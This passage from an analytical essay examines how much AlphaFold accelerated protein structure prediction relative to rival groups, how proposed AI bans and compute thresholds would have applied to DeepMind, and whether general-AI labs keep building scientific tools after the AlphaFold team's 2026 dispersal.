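The figures before 2020 are rough. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* charts the top two groups' scores, and *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by the pseudonymous blogger automatic-ally (2018), gives the winning scores as 40 in 2016 and about 58 in 2018. AlQuraishi estimated that DeepMind improved on the previous round by about 1.8 times the recent average, and that the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the average. The average improvement was therefore about ten points, which puts Zhang's group at about 50 in 2018. The 2014 figure is inferred from AlQuraishi's remark that the field improved about as much between 2014 and 2016 as it did when DeepMind arrived.

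The 2020 figures come from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021), which assessed that year's hard targets. The other groups' score of 66.5 combines the best predictions from more than 100 entries, so any single group's average would be lower. The paper compares it with 62 for the top predictions of 2018, which included AlphaFold 1's. So by 2020 the other groups together had passed the level that the whole field, including DeepMind, had reached two years earlier.

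### A modest lead, then a huge one

DeepMind joined a field that was already improving quickly. Much of the improvement came from better predictions of which amino acids touch. CASP scores these predictions by the percentage of a program's most confident contacts that are real. For many years the best programs scored little more than 20%. The best score rose to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, according to the organisers' overview of the 2018 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). Better statistics explain most of the first jump and deep learning the second. Several groups did about equally well in 2018, so DeepMind was not the only one to benefit from deep learning.

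Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) point out in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold 1 had the best overall results at CASP13 but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. They call its performance "more incremental than transformational". Its lead was larger on the harder targets. Even on those, the best predictions from any group came within 3 ångströms of the true backbone only for several small proteins, according to *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*. A university team led from Missouri, which also used deep learning to predict distances, came third out of 98 groups (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*).

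In 2020, no other group was close to matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Jumper and colleagues report that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8. They calculated the error for each protein by overlaying the predicted and measured structures and taking the root-mean-square distance between the two positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom. They left out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids so that a loose end would not dominate the result. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms.

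AlphaFold 2's median GDT score across all targets was 92.4. The official ranking adds up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for its target. The Prediction Center's *14th Community Wide Experiment* lists totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 90.8 for David Baker's group, which came second. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets.

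For some proteins, the gap between AlphaFold 2 and the next best methods decided whether a prediction was useful. Lupas and his colleagues had X-ray data on a microbial protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. They entered it in the 2020 contest after seeing predictions from DeepMind, which was competing anonymously. One assessor thought the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's team solved the structure easily using DeepMind's prediction as a starting point. The next best predictions had the right overall fold, with GDT scores of about 55 against AlphaFold 2's 80, but they had too many local errors to help.

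A rival that only got most folds right would therefore not have matched AlphaFold 2. The other groups had nearly reached that lower standard on the hard targets by 2020. Kinch and colleagues found that those groups, between them, had the right fold for over 81% of these targets.

### How the field caught up with AlphaFold 1

DeepMind's 2018 lead lasted less than two years. AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind gave two talks at that year's conference, with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. In November 2019 Baker's group and its collaborators posted a program called trRosetta, which predicted how pairs of amino acids are oriented as well as how far apart they are. It did slightly better than AlphaFold 1 on the hard proteins from the 2018 contest, though the structures of those proteins were public by then.

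The runner-up in the 2020 blind test was an updated trRosetta, which was more accurate than AlphaFold 1 had been in 2018 (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*). Even automatic servers, which have to return a prediction within 72 hours, did about as well in 2020 as the best groups of any kind had done in 2018, according to the organisers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). DeepMind had not released AlphaFold 1's full code, so the other groups had to write their own.

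Some other groups were working on ideas like those in AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in three-dimensional space and give consistent results however the protein is turned. He found it "a bit painful to get scooped" and said the networks' computing demands had slowed his group. Researchers at Facebook had trained a transformer on 250 million protein sequences by 2019. The Chinese technology company Tencent entered the 2020 contest with a server called tFold. For Lupas's protein, 11 other groups submitted tFold's prediction as their own best answer, some with minor changes.

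By 2020 academic groups had the data and some of the right ideas, and large technology companies were taking an interest, but none of them had yet combined those ideas into a program that worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 2.

### RoseTTAFold and later copies

Baker's group came close in about six months. In June 2021 it posted RoseTTAFold, which passes information back and forth between the sequence, a map of distances and a three-dimensional structure. *Science* published the group's paper on 15 July, the same day *Nature* published the AlphaFold 2 paper. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe RoseTTAFold's reported accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's, but Baker's group said only that it was "approaching" DeepMind's. After searching the databases for related sequences, RoseTTAFold could predict the backbone of a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids in about ten minutes on a single gaming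 graphics card.

Baker's group acknowledged DeepMind's influence in its paper. It began the abstract with DeepMind's results at the 2020 conference and explained that it then explored networks using related ideas. The group still had to work out much of the design itself.

Later groups had more to go on:

| Program | Released | What its makers had from DeepMind | Time since DeepMind's disclosure |
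|---|---|---|---|
| trRosetta | November 2019 | Two talks on AlphaFold 1 | About a year |
| RoseTTAFold | June 2021 | One vague talk on AlphaFold 2 | Six to seven months |
| OpenFold | June 2022 | AlphaFold 2's full paper, prediction code and trained networks | Eleven months |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's paper | Six months |

Outside groups can now extend the work on AlphaFold without DeepMind. OpenFold's developers, who included AlQuraishi's group, wrote the training code that DeepMind had not released. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-1, which is about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Its successor, Boltz-2, released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a potential drug will bind to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not do. John Moult told Scientific American in August 2026 that the break-up of the AlphaFold team would have no serious impact,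 "because other people are now doing it, too."

Copying a result is much easier than reaching it first, so the table doesn't show that the world would have waited only six months or a year for AlphaFold 2. Suppose a problem has 20 plausible approaches, only one works, and each takes a team a year to test. A team that tries them in random order will need ten and a half years on average. Knowing which one works would cut that to one year.

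AlQuraishi makes a similar point by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering ones. Engineering problems can be very hard, but experts know roughly which pieces they need. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether existing data and methods were enough to predict structures this accurately, and the answer might have taken "a year, a decade, or a century" to find. Once DeepMind had succeeded, rivals could learn from even a vague talk that the effort was worthwhile and roughly where to look.

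RoseTTAFold is better evidence than OpenFold or Boltz, because its makers knew the fewest details of AlphaFold 2. It shows that at least one academic group had the skill and the computers to come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. But that group had spent the two years before DeepMind's talk improving trRosetta, which still predicted distances and angles before building the structure, so it probably needed DeepMind's demonstration more than it needed hardware.

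CASP's later rounds don't settle the matter either, because entrants could build on AlphaFold. At the 2022 conference, Zhang said that "Everyone is using AlphaFold", according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* describes a system for the 2024 round built on AlphaFold 2 and 3. The developers' versions of the two programs had average scores of 82.5 and 83.8 on 12 single-chain targets, but those scores don't show what the developers would have achieved without DeepMind's work.

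### No AlphaFold 2, or no DeepMind

People often confuse two counterfactuals. In one, DeepMind wins the 2018 contest, explains AlphaFold 1 and then leaves the field. In the other, it never works on proteins.

The other groups' 2020 scores are a good guide to progress without AlphaFold 2, since those groups had learned from AlphaFold 1 but had not yet seen its successor. They needed another 18 points on the hard targets to match AlphaFold 2. At ten points per round, the average for 2012 to 2016, that would have taken almost two rounds, or about four years. At 4.5 points per round, the rise from 62 in 2018 to 66.5 in 2020, it would have taken about eight years. The slower rate is probably too pessimistic because the 62 includes AlphaFold 1's own predictions. But neither estimate allows for another long stall like the one before 2014.

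Without DeepMind at all, the wait would probably have been longer. According to AlQuraishi, Xu's and Zhang's groups might together have matched AlphaFold 1, but perhaps not until the 2020 contest. If all later progress had also been delayed by two years, an equivalent of AlphaFold 2 would have arrived between about 2026 and 2030.

The size of that extra delay is uncertain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind's 2018 methods were "very clearly and directly built on" ideas from the CASP community, so other groups already had most of the ideas behind them. DeepMind's success may also have driven some researchers away. AlQuraishi reported in 2018 that academics almost universally wondered whether to keep competing with it, though he also expected the publicity to attract new students. Tencent may have entered partly because DeepMind had shown that a technology company could win. DeepMind's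 first entry probably sped up its rivals overall, because they could use its methods at once, while the loss of researchers would have taken longer to affect results.

### What experts expected

AlQuraishi has given the most useful dated estimates. In December 2018 he wrote that something like a solution to predicting a protein's overall fold was conceivable within about five years, but he expected full detail to take much longer. After the 2020 results he recalled having thought that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. He hadn't published that forecast, so we have only his memory for it, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his error.

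He also recalled expecting a typical backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022. He judged that the runner-up's 2020 results were about in line with this, so the rest of the field was progressing roughly as he had expected and DeepMind had jumped ahead. If the whole field had stayed on his schedule, an equivalent of AlphaFold 2 would have arrived up to nine years later than it did. But his forecasts were for a field that included DeepMind, and he might have expected a longer wait without it.

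Others were also surprised but gave less precise dates. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and then president of the Royal Society, said the breakthrough had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Moult said he had wondered whether the field would ever solve the problem. A doctoral student writing on Blopig, the blog of a protein research group at Oxford, had chosen the subject assuming that a near-solution would take several more years of work in many areas. The student was thinking of changing topics three days after the announcement.

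These reactions are good evidence that experts thought the problem was hard, but weaker evidence of how long other groups would have taken to solve it, because the same experts had just learned that they had misjudged it. AlQuraishi concluded that structure prediction was, in some ways, easier than people had thought. If so, it was also easier for Baker's group, and earlier forecasts were probably too long for every group.

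On the other hand, a widespread mistake can slow a field down. In 2008, CASP's organisers added a contest for refining rough predictions because they believed that atomic accuracy would require simulating the forces between atoms. They now think they were wrong. AlQuraishi says he too might have doubted that anyone could match AlphaFold 2's accuracy without such physics. Groups that thought this physics was essential had less reason to try what DeepMind tried.

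If AlphaFold 2 had not existed, a delay of three to eight years seems most plausible. If DeepMind had not existed either, the delay would perhaps have been a year or two longer. A delay of several decades is hard to believe, because many groups were using deep learning by 2020 and one of them quickly followed DeepMind's lead.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much DeepMind's credit depends on its rivals' prospects. Suppose that, from 2020, the other groups together had a constant chance p of success each year. They would succeed in the first year with probability p, in the second with probability (1 − p)p, and so on. The expected delay in years is

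1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)p + 3 × (1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

Suppose also that AlphaFold 2 is worth £1 billion a year to the world. This figure and the values of p are invented for illustration.

| Yearly chance p | Expected delay | Value of DeepMind being first | Chance that nobody else succeeds within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | £10 billion | 59% |
| 25% | 4 years | £4 billion | 24% |
| 50% | 2 years | £2 billion | 3% |

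If p is 10% rather than 50%, DeepMind's contribution is five times as large, although the program is the same. Even at 50%, being first is worth £2 billion, far more than AlphaFold 2 seems to have cost. An advocate of tool AI can therefore accept that DeepMind did the world a great service without accepting that only DeepMind could have done it.

The CASP record isn't enough to determine p, the yearly chance that another group would have reached AlphaFold 2's level. Other groups failed to reach it in the two years after the 2018 contest, but the chance of two failures in a row is 81% if p is 10%, 56% if it is 25% and 25% if it is 50%. The failures are only about three times as likely at the lowest value as at the highest. The result also depends on when we start counting, and no year is obviously correct. If we start in 2016, the chances of four failures in a row are 66%, 32% and 6%, and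 the ratio is about ten to one.

We can't observe how long other groups would have taken without AlphaFold 2, because after 2020 they all knew about it. Their chance of solving the problem in a given year probably rose over time, since the PDB was growing, computing was getting cheaper and more machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in proteins. If that chance had started at 10% and risen by ten percentage points a year, the expected delay would have been 3.7 years, compared with ten years if it had stayed at 10%.

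## What a tool-only rule would have allowed

A "world restricted to tools" could mean anything from an international ban on superintelligence to a habit among funders, and these would have affected DeepMind very differently. To compare them, we can suppose that Britain and the United States had adopted one of four specific rules in 2010, and apply that rule to what went into AlphaFold over the next ten years.

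### Four rules

The loosest rule bans only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text presents "innovative AI tools" favorably and describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An AI only as capable as a person would therefore stay legal, so this rule is looser than a true tool-only regime.

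In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a broader ban, which faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition that also covers AGI.

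Aguirre's proposal, the second rule, sets stricter requirements for systems that combine more of three properties, which are autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer may freely train a system that is strong in only one of the three but must register one that is strong in two. If a system is strong in all three, the developer needs "pre-approval of safety and security plan" from the government and faces strict liability, which means paying for any harm even without being at fault. The proposal is often summed up as a ban on systems that combine all three, but the flat ban applies only to systems that exceed 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations per second in use.

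The other two rules are hypothetical. One is a bar on aims: "No organisation may have the creation of AGI as its stated purpose, or raise money for that purpose." The other is a funding norm that forbids nothing: "Funders should prefer AI projects that address a defined scientific problem to projects that aim at general AI."

### The rules applied to DeepMind

| | Ban on superintelligence | Aguirre's tiers | Bar on AGI as an aim | Funding norm |
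|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding and fundraising | Unclear, probably permitted: early research may not count as "development" | Permitted: the tiers cover systems, not companies' aims | Forbidden: the founders wanted to build AGI | Permitted, but funders who followed the norm would say no |
| Atari and Go research | Permitted: the programs only played games | Permitted: AlphaGo was narrow, though a later program might need registration | Forbidden at DeepMind, permitted at labs without the aim | Permitted, but low on the list for money |
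| Attention networks | Permitted: far below superintelligence | Permitted: no limit on methods | Permitted: the main work came from Montreal and Google | Permitted: translation was the purpose |
| Google's chips | Permitted: ordinary computing equipment | Permitted: too slow to trigger extra checks | Permitted: Google wanted them for its own products | Permitted: Google paid for them itself |
| AlphaFold project | Permitted: one narrow task | Permitted: no conditions on training | Forbidden at DeepMind, permitted elsewhere | Permitted and favoured |

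DeepMind's founding is the hardest case under a superintelligence ban. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the Statement to rule out actions with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. DeepMind would easily have passed that test when it was founded, because its AI could not yet win at Pong. A stricter official might have objected because co-founder Shane Legg's doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*.

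Aguirre's tiers would have restricted game-playing research very little. Keep the Future Human describes AlphaGo as "capable but narrow and very controllable". But Aguirre lists MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance, as both general and highly intelligent. DeepMind would have had to register it and pass an independent audit before deploying it. Calling MuZero general is debatable, because DeepMind used a general learning method to train a separate, narrow network for each game.

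Google began designing its AI chips in 2013 because it feared that voice search would force it to double the size of its data centres. Aguirre would require extra checks on clusters capable of 10^18 operations per second. Google's largest system of the generation that trained AlphaFold 2 ran at about a tenth of that speed.

AlphaFold is on Aguirre's list of systems that are intelligent but not general, so DeepMind could have trained it without telling anyone. Releasing it might have required a safety case, a documented argument that the risks were acceptable. Aguirre suggests stricter treatment for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. Sanders and Casar's bill raises a similar problem because it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the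 capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. Predicting a protein's shape is a long way from designing a weapon, but a cautious regulator could have delayed the free database for months.

The two rules about what systems can do would probably have allowed every technical step that led to AlphaFold. The rule about labs' aims would have allowed most of the ingredients but outlawed DeepMind, the lab that combined them. If DeepMind had never existed as a result, accurate structure prediction would probably have arrived several years later.

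If a rule barred companies that said they aimed to build AGI, a founder could evade it by not saying so. In early 2014 DeepMind's one-page website said the company was building "general-purpose learning algorithms", with first uses in simulations, e-commerce and games. That description might have satisfied a regulator. But founders who kept quiet about AGI would have found it harder to recruit people who wanted to build it, and the main reason to think the aim mattered is that it attracted those people. The rule could therefore do damage even if every lab evaded it.

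Unlike the other rules, a funding norm that moved even £20 million to academic groups could have given AlphaFold's rivals the engineers they lacked. But funders could easily have ignored the norm, and DeepMind needed only a few rich backers who disagreed with it. President George W. Bush's 2001 restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research had a similar weakness. It left the research legal, and three years later California's voters approved $3 billion to fund it.

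### Limits on computing power

Several current proposals draw their lines by counting the operations a computer performs in training. AlphaFold 2's final training run used 128 chip cores for about 11 days, and each core can perform at most about 6 × 10^13 operations per second. The upper limit is therefore

128 × 6 × 10^13 × 11 × 86,400 ≈ 7 × 10^21 operations

The real figure is lower, because chips rarely run at full speed. Two of the thresholds below come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, when it had a different name. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's full text. The figure for Sanders and Casar's bill comes from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan,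 2026).

| Proposal | Operations in training | What happens above the line | Multiple of AlphaFold 2's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run | 1.4 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban | 140 |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10^25 | Pause, then a government charter | 1,400 |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | Ban | 140,000 |

AlphaFold 2 falls below every threshold, though only just below the first. The total might pass 10^22 if officials also counted the earlier network that generated some of its training data, as Aguirre would. He would exclude discarded trial models, so DeepMind's many failed experiments would not have added to the total.

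AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's largest Go program, would have faced more scrutiny. It used around 10^23 operations by outside estimates, and MIRI's draft would have required American and Chinese inspectors to be at the training site to approve it.

### Limits on general methods

A rule that restricts research into general methods would have been a bigger threat to AlphaFold than any of the four. MIRI's draft treaty has such a rule, although Scher and colleagues clearly want to protect tools. Research on specific applications, including drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged". But the treaty would restrict training methods for general-purpose AI that greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, as well as the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips".

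They include these restrictions because a cap on computing power alone doesn't work for long. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Without limits on research, a dangerous system would eventually fit on ordinary consumer computers.

The transformer shows how hard such a rule would have been to apply. In 2017 its inventors presented it mainly as a better way to translate, which sounds like a permitted application. Scher and colleagues now cite it as an example of a dangerous leap, because by one estimate it cut the computation that language models needed by a factor of 7.2. An official who allowed it as a translation tool would have missed one of the most important steps towards general AI. Blocking it would have taken away much of what AlphaFold 2 was built from, although nobody knew in 2017 that it would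 be useful for proteins.

Google's chips would have been easier to judge under a tool-only rule, since they were built to run neural networks faster. If no new chips had been made after 2010, AlphaFold 2's final run would have taken about 12 weeks on 1,000 of that year's best graphics cards for scientific computing, assuming they ran at full speed. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, probably too little for the network as DeepMind designed it. The team also had to try many designs, and 12 weeks is a long time to wait to find out that one has failed.

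### Whether investors would have paid

The best reply from the AGI side is that DeepMind could not have followed a lawful technical path to AlphaFold without funding. Few investors would pay for years of research whose final goal was illegal. Some of DeepMind's early backers invested because it aimed to build general AI, so a superintelligence ban might have ended the company by driving them away, even if the ban was never enforced against it.

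The strength of this reply depends on the rule. The 2025 Statement would have left human-level AI legal, and investors could still have hoped to profit from it. Aguirre's tiers would have allowed AGI if its makers could show it was safe. Sanders and Casar's wording would have done more damage, because it covers AGI itself and carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

Investors' time horizons also matter. In 2011 Legg wrote that he expected human-level AI around 2028, but a typical venture capital fund lasts about ten years. Early backers therefore had to expect to make their return by selling their shares, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. A ban would have lowered the price by reducing the expected profits from human-level AI, but Google could still have used the staff and their methods in its own products. A temporary ban would have lowered it less. The campaign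 group ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, for example, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. If that period had started in 2010, it would have ended two years after Legg's date.

Supporters of tool-only development answer that investors move their money to whatever remains legal. Keep the Future Human argues that if caps stopped companies from making ever-larger models, they would put the resources into smaller, more specialised ones. Aguirre goes further, claiming that good regulation changes "the direction, not amount, of innovation". He gives no data, and other industries suggest that this is true only under some conditions.

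Gene editing supports him. Dozens of countries forbid the creation of gene-edited babies, yet investors have put billions into gene editing for existing patients. In 2023 British regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. Genetically modified crops are a counterexample. European law allowed companies to test them in fields, but approvals to grow them commercially were rare and slow. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. Research remained legal in Germany, but companies had much less reason to fund it.

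The difference is whether the permitted work can pay for itself. Treating sickle-cell disease is valuable even if embryo editing is banned, but a field trial is worth little to a company that can't sell the crop. Before about 2013, DeepMind was more like the crop company, because investors saw few uses for a program that played Atari games. Once deep learning had commercial uses, DeepMind was more like a gene-editing company. A ban on superintelligence in 2010 could therefore have stopped DeepMind from getting started, but the same ban in 2014 would probably have left AlphaFold's funding intact.

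Money redirected from general-AI labs would also have had to reach people who would use it for work like AlphaFold. An investor who gave up on AGI in 2011 would more likely have backed a phone app than a protein laboratory. A tiny share of the redirected money would have covered AlphaFold's cost, but someone would still have had to choose the problem and give a team several years to work on it.

### A rule in 2010 and a rule now

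A ban adopted today would do less harm to tools like AlphaFold, because the general methods already exist. Anyone can read how transformers work or download a trained protein model. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, their proposed limit. They accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using the openly released ones, and would restrict only large modifications. Keep the Future Human quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who says that the language models of the GPT-4 era could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth without any larger ones. Investors also now know that specialised AI can attract customers, which they had to take on trust in 2010.

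Other changes mean that a ban would give up more today than in 2010. Back then, a ban on AI that matched people across a broad range of tasks would have covered no existing system. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that general-purpose systems had "reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks", and they have become much more capable since. Sanders and Casar's definition could therefore cover products already on sale, including some that scientists use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", but its wording may cover more than he intends.

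Biology models have also grown. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, and the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2 took about twice as many a year later. Both totals are well over 100 times AlphaFold 2's. They are under the bill's threshold and far below Aguirre's, but at or above the level where MIRI's draft would ban training. The models' makers would have to rely on the draft's provision for exceptions, which mentions medical technology.

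These limits would also have to tighten over time. Suppose officials cut each limit to a third every year to keep up with better methods, instead of restricting research. MIRI's upper limit would fall to the size of AlphaFold 2's final run in about four and a half years, the bill's in six and a half and Aguirre's in just under 11. Aguirre's cap applies to every model, however narrow, so it would eventually need an exemption for scientific tools. Officials would then have to judge which models are narrow, which a simple count of operations was supposed to make unnecessary.

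Restricting research instead would keep the limits where they are, but it would also prevent the invention of new methods. Some of those methods would probably help scientific tools, as attention helped AlphaFold, and officials today are no better able to identify them than they would have been in 2010.

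## Whether general-AI labs keep building scientific tools

The argument for general-AI labs relies partly on the prediction that they will produce more tools like AlphaFold. DeepMind has released several since 2020, for DNA and weather as well as proteins. But it has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved much of its effort to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Organisations with no plans to build AGI now make similar tools.

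### The AlphaFold team disperses

The Financial Times reported the break-up of DeepMind's AlphaFold team on 29 July 2026. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Some of the researchers now work on Gemini-based projects, while others moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs.

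John Jumper stopped working on proteins before he left Google. Earlier in 2026, he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined "Code Strike", a Google team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. In June, Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also from the AlphaFold team, chose Anthropic too.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

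DeepMind described a less abrupt change, telling Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. A spokesperson also said that many of the researchers still work at Google, DeepMind or Isomorphic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*. The public database is still online, and EMBL, the European laboratory that runs it with DeepMind, has updated it to match the latest protein sequences.

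Nearly a quarter of the authors have left, but that is at most about 5.6% a year counting from the publication of AlphaFold 2 in 2021 (0.944^5 ≈ 0.75), and many technology companies lose over 10% of their staff each year. The reassignments are better evidence of DeepMind's priorities, because DeepMind chose them.

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the break-up, because DeepMind had passed the test it chose. Debora Marks of Harvard said she would have done the same, as she saw no reason to carry on once the work was done.

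They are right about the problem that DeepMind set out to solve in 2016. But Moult also said that a "whole string" of related problems remains, including how other molecules bind to proteins. Two programs released in 2026 made large gains on binding, so there was plenty left for a protein team to do. Isomorphic built one of them and keeps it private, and a team that Meta had laid off built the other.

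### Free tools at companies in a hurry

Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. AlphaFold was cheap by Google's standards, but even a cheap project can be hard to defend if its staff could be working on something the company urgently wants. DeepMind's researchers had no product competing for their time in 2018, but by 2026 they had Gemini, and Google was about six months behind its rivals in coding, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). Google had just reported quarterly revenue of $120 billion, but its capital spending had pushed free cash flow below zero for the first time since 2004.

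Meta had faced a similar choice three years earlier. In late 2022 its researchers introduced ESMFold, which predicted protein structures up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold 2, though less accurately. It used a language model trained on protein sequences rather than text. Meta laid off the team, about a dozen people, in spring 2023. Former team member Yaniv Shmueli said this showed that Meta was putting commercial AI ahead of scientific projects, according to The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*. Joëlle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, said the company remained committed to exploratory research.

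Meta wasn't strictly a general-AI lab yet, since Mark Zuckerberg only announced the aim of building general intelligence in January 2024. But it faced the same pressure to compete on chatbots as DeepMind did, and its protein team's work was clearly unfinished.

The research continued after Meta dropped it because others funded it. Alex Rives, who had led the project at Meta, and some of his colleagues founded EvolutionaryScale, the start-up that made ESM3. The start-up had raised $142 million by June 2024, with the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross leading the round, according to Fortune (2024). Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started with his wife, Priscilla Chan, later recruited the team, as Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports.

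In May 2026 the team released ESMFold2, which anyone can use for free. It is better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, even when given only the sequence, without the alignment of related proteins that AlphaFold relies on. Biohub (2026) also used it to design proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the small designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of those based on antibodies.

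This counts against the claim that only general-AI labs will build such tools. It also counts slightly against the other side, because the charity continued research that had begun in a technology company's AI laboratory, and the original ESMFold borrowed part of its design from AlphaFold 2.

### Tools from both kinds of organisation

DeepMind's most important recent tool for biology is probably AlphaGenome. It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how active a gene is, which helps researchers judge what a mutation does. Earlier programs could either read a long stretch or give fine detail, but AlphaGenome does both. It matched or beat the best outside program in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources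 AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 scientists were already using it online when DeepMind open-sourced it in January 2026.

AlphaGenome improved on programs that were already strong. One of its closest predecessors, Borzoi, came from Calico, an Alphabet company that studies ageing and has no plans to build AGI. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on genomes from across the tree of life and can also write new sequences. Evo 2 still had a link to a general-AI lab, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked on it during a sabbatical.

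AI weather forecasting, like protein structure prediction, depended on a public archive, but several groups developed it at about the same time, so DeepMind had no long lead. DeepMind posted a paper on its GraphCast model in December 2022, less than two months after the Chinese company Huawei had posted one on a rival model, Pangu-Weather. Both models learned from decades of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, had reconstructed and made public. The centre then built its own AI model, drawing on ideas from GraphCast, and put it into regular use in February 2025.

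Alphabet's largest recent advance is IsoDDE, the drug-design system that Isomorphic announced in February 2026. On the protein and drug combinations least like its training data, it is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that in a test on 334 unfamiliar antibody structures, IsoDDE produced highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as MIT's Boltz-2. It also beats slower, physics-based methods at estimating how tightly a drug will bind.

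Mohammed AlQuraishi called Isomorphic's IsoDDE a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details." Isomorphic's 27-page technical report says little about how the system works, and its president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal more. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* that Isomorphic had been seeking access to drug companies' private structures. If those structures explain the improvement, universities may not be able to match it with better ideas alone. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data explains the improvement, because his team is still finding improvements with public data.

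IsoDDE doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. It suggests that a company with a narrower aim than AGI can build excellent tools, at least if it starts with people from DeepMind and money from Alphabet.

| Field | General-AI lab or its offshoot | Organisation with no AGI aim |
|---|---|---|
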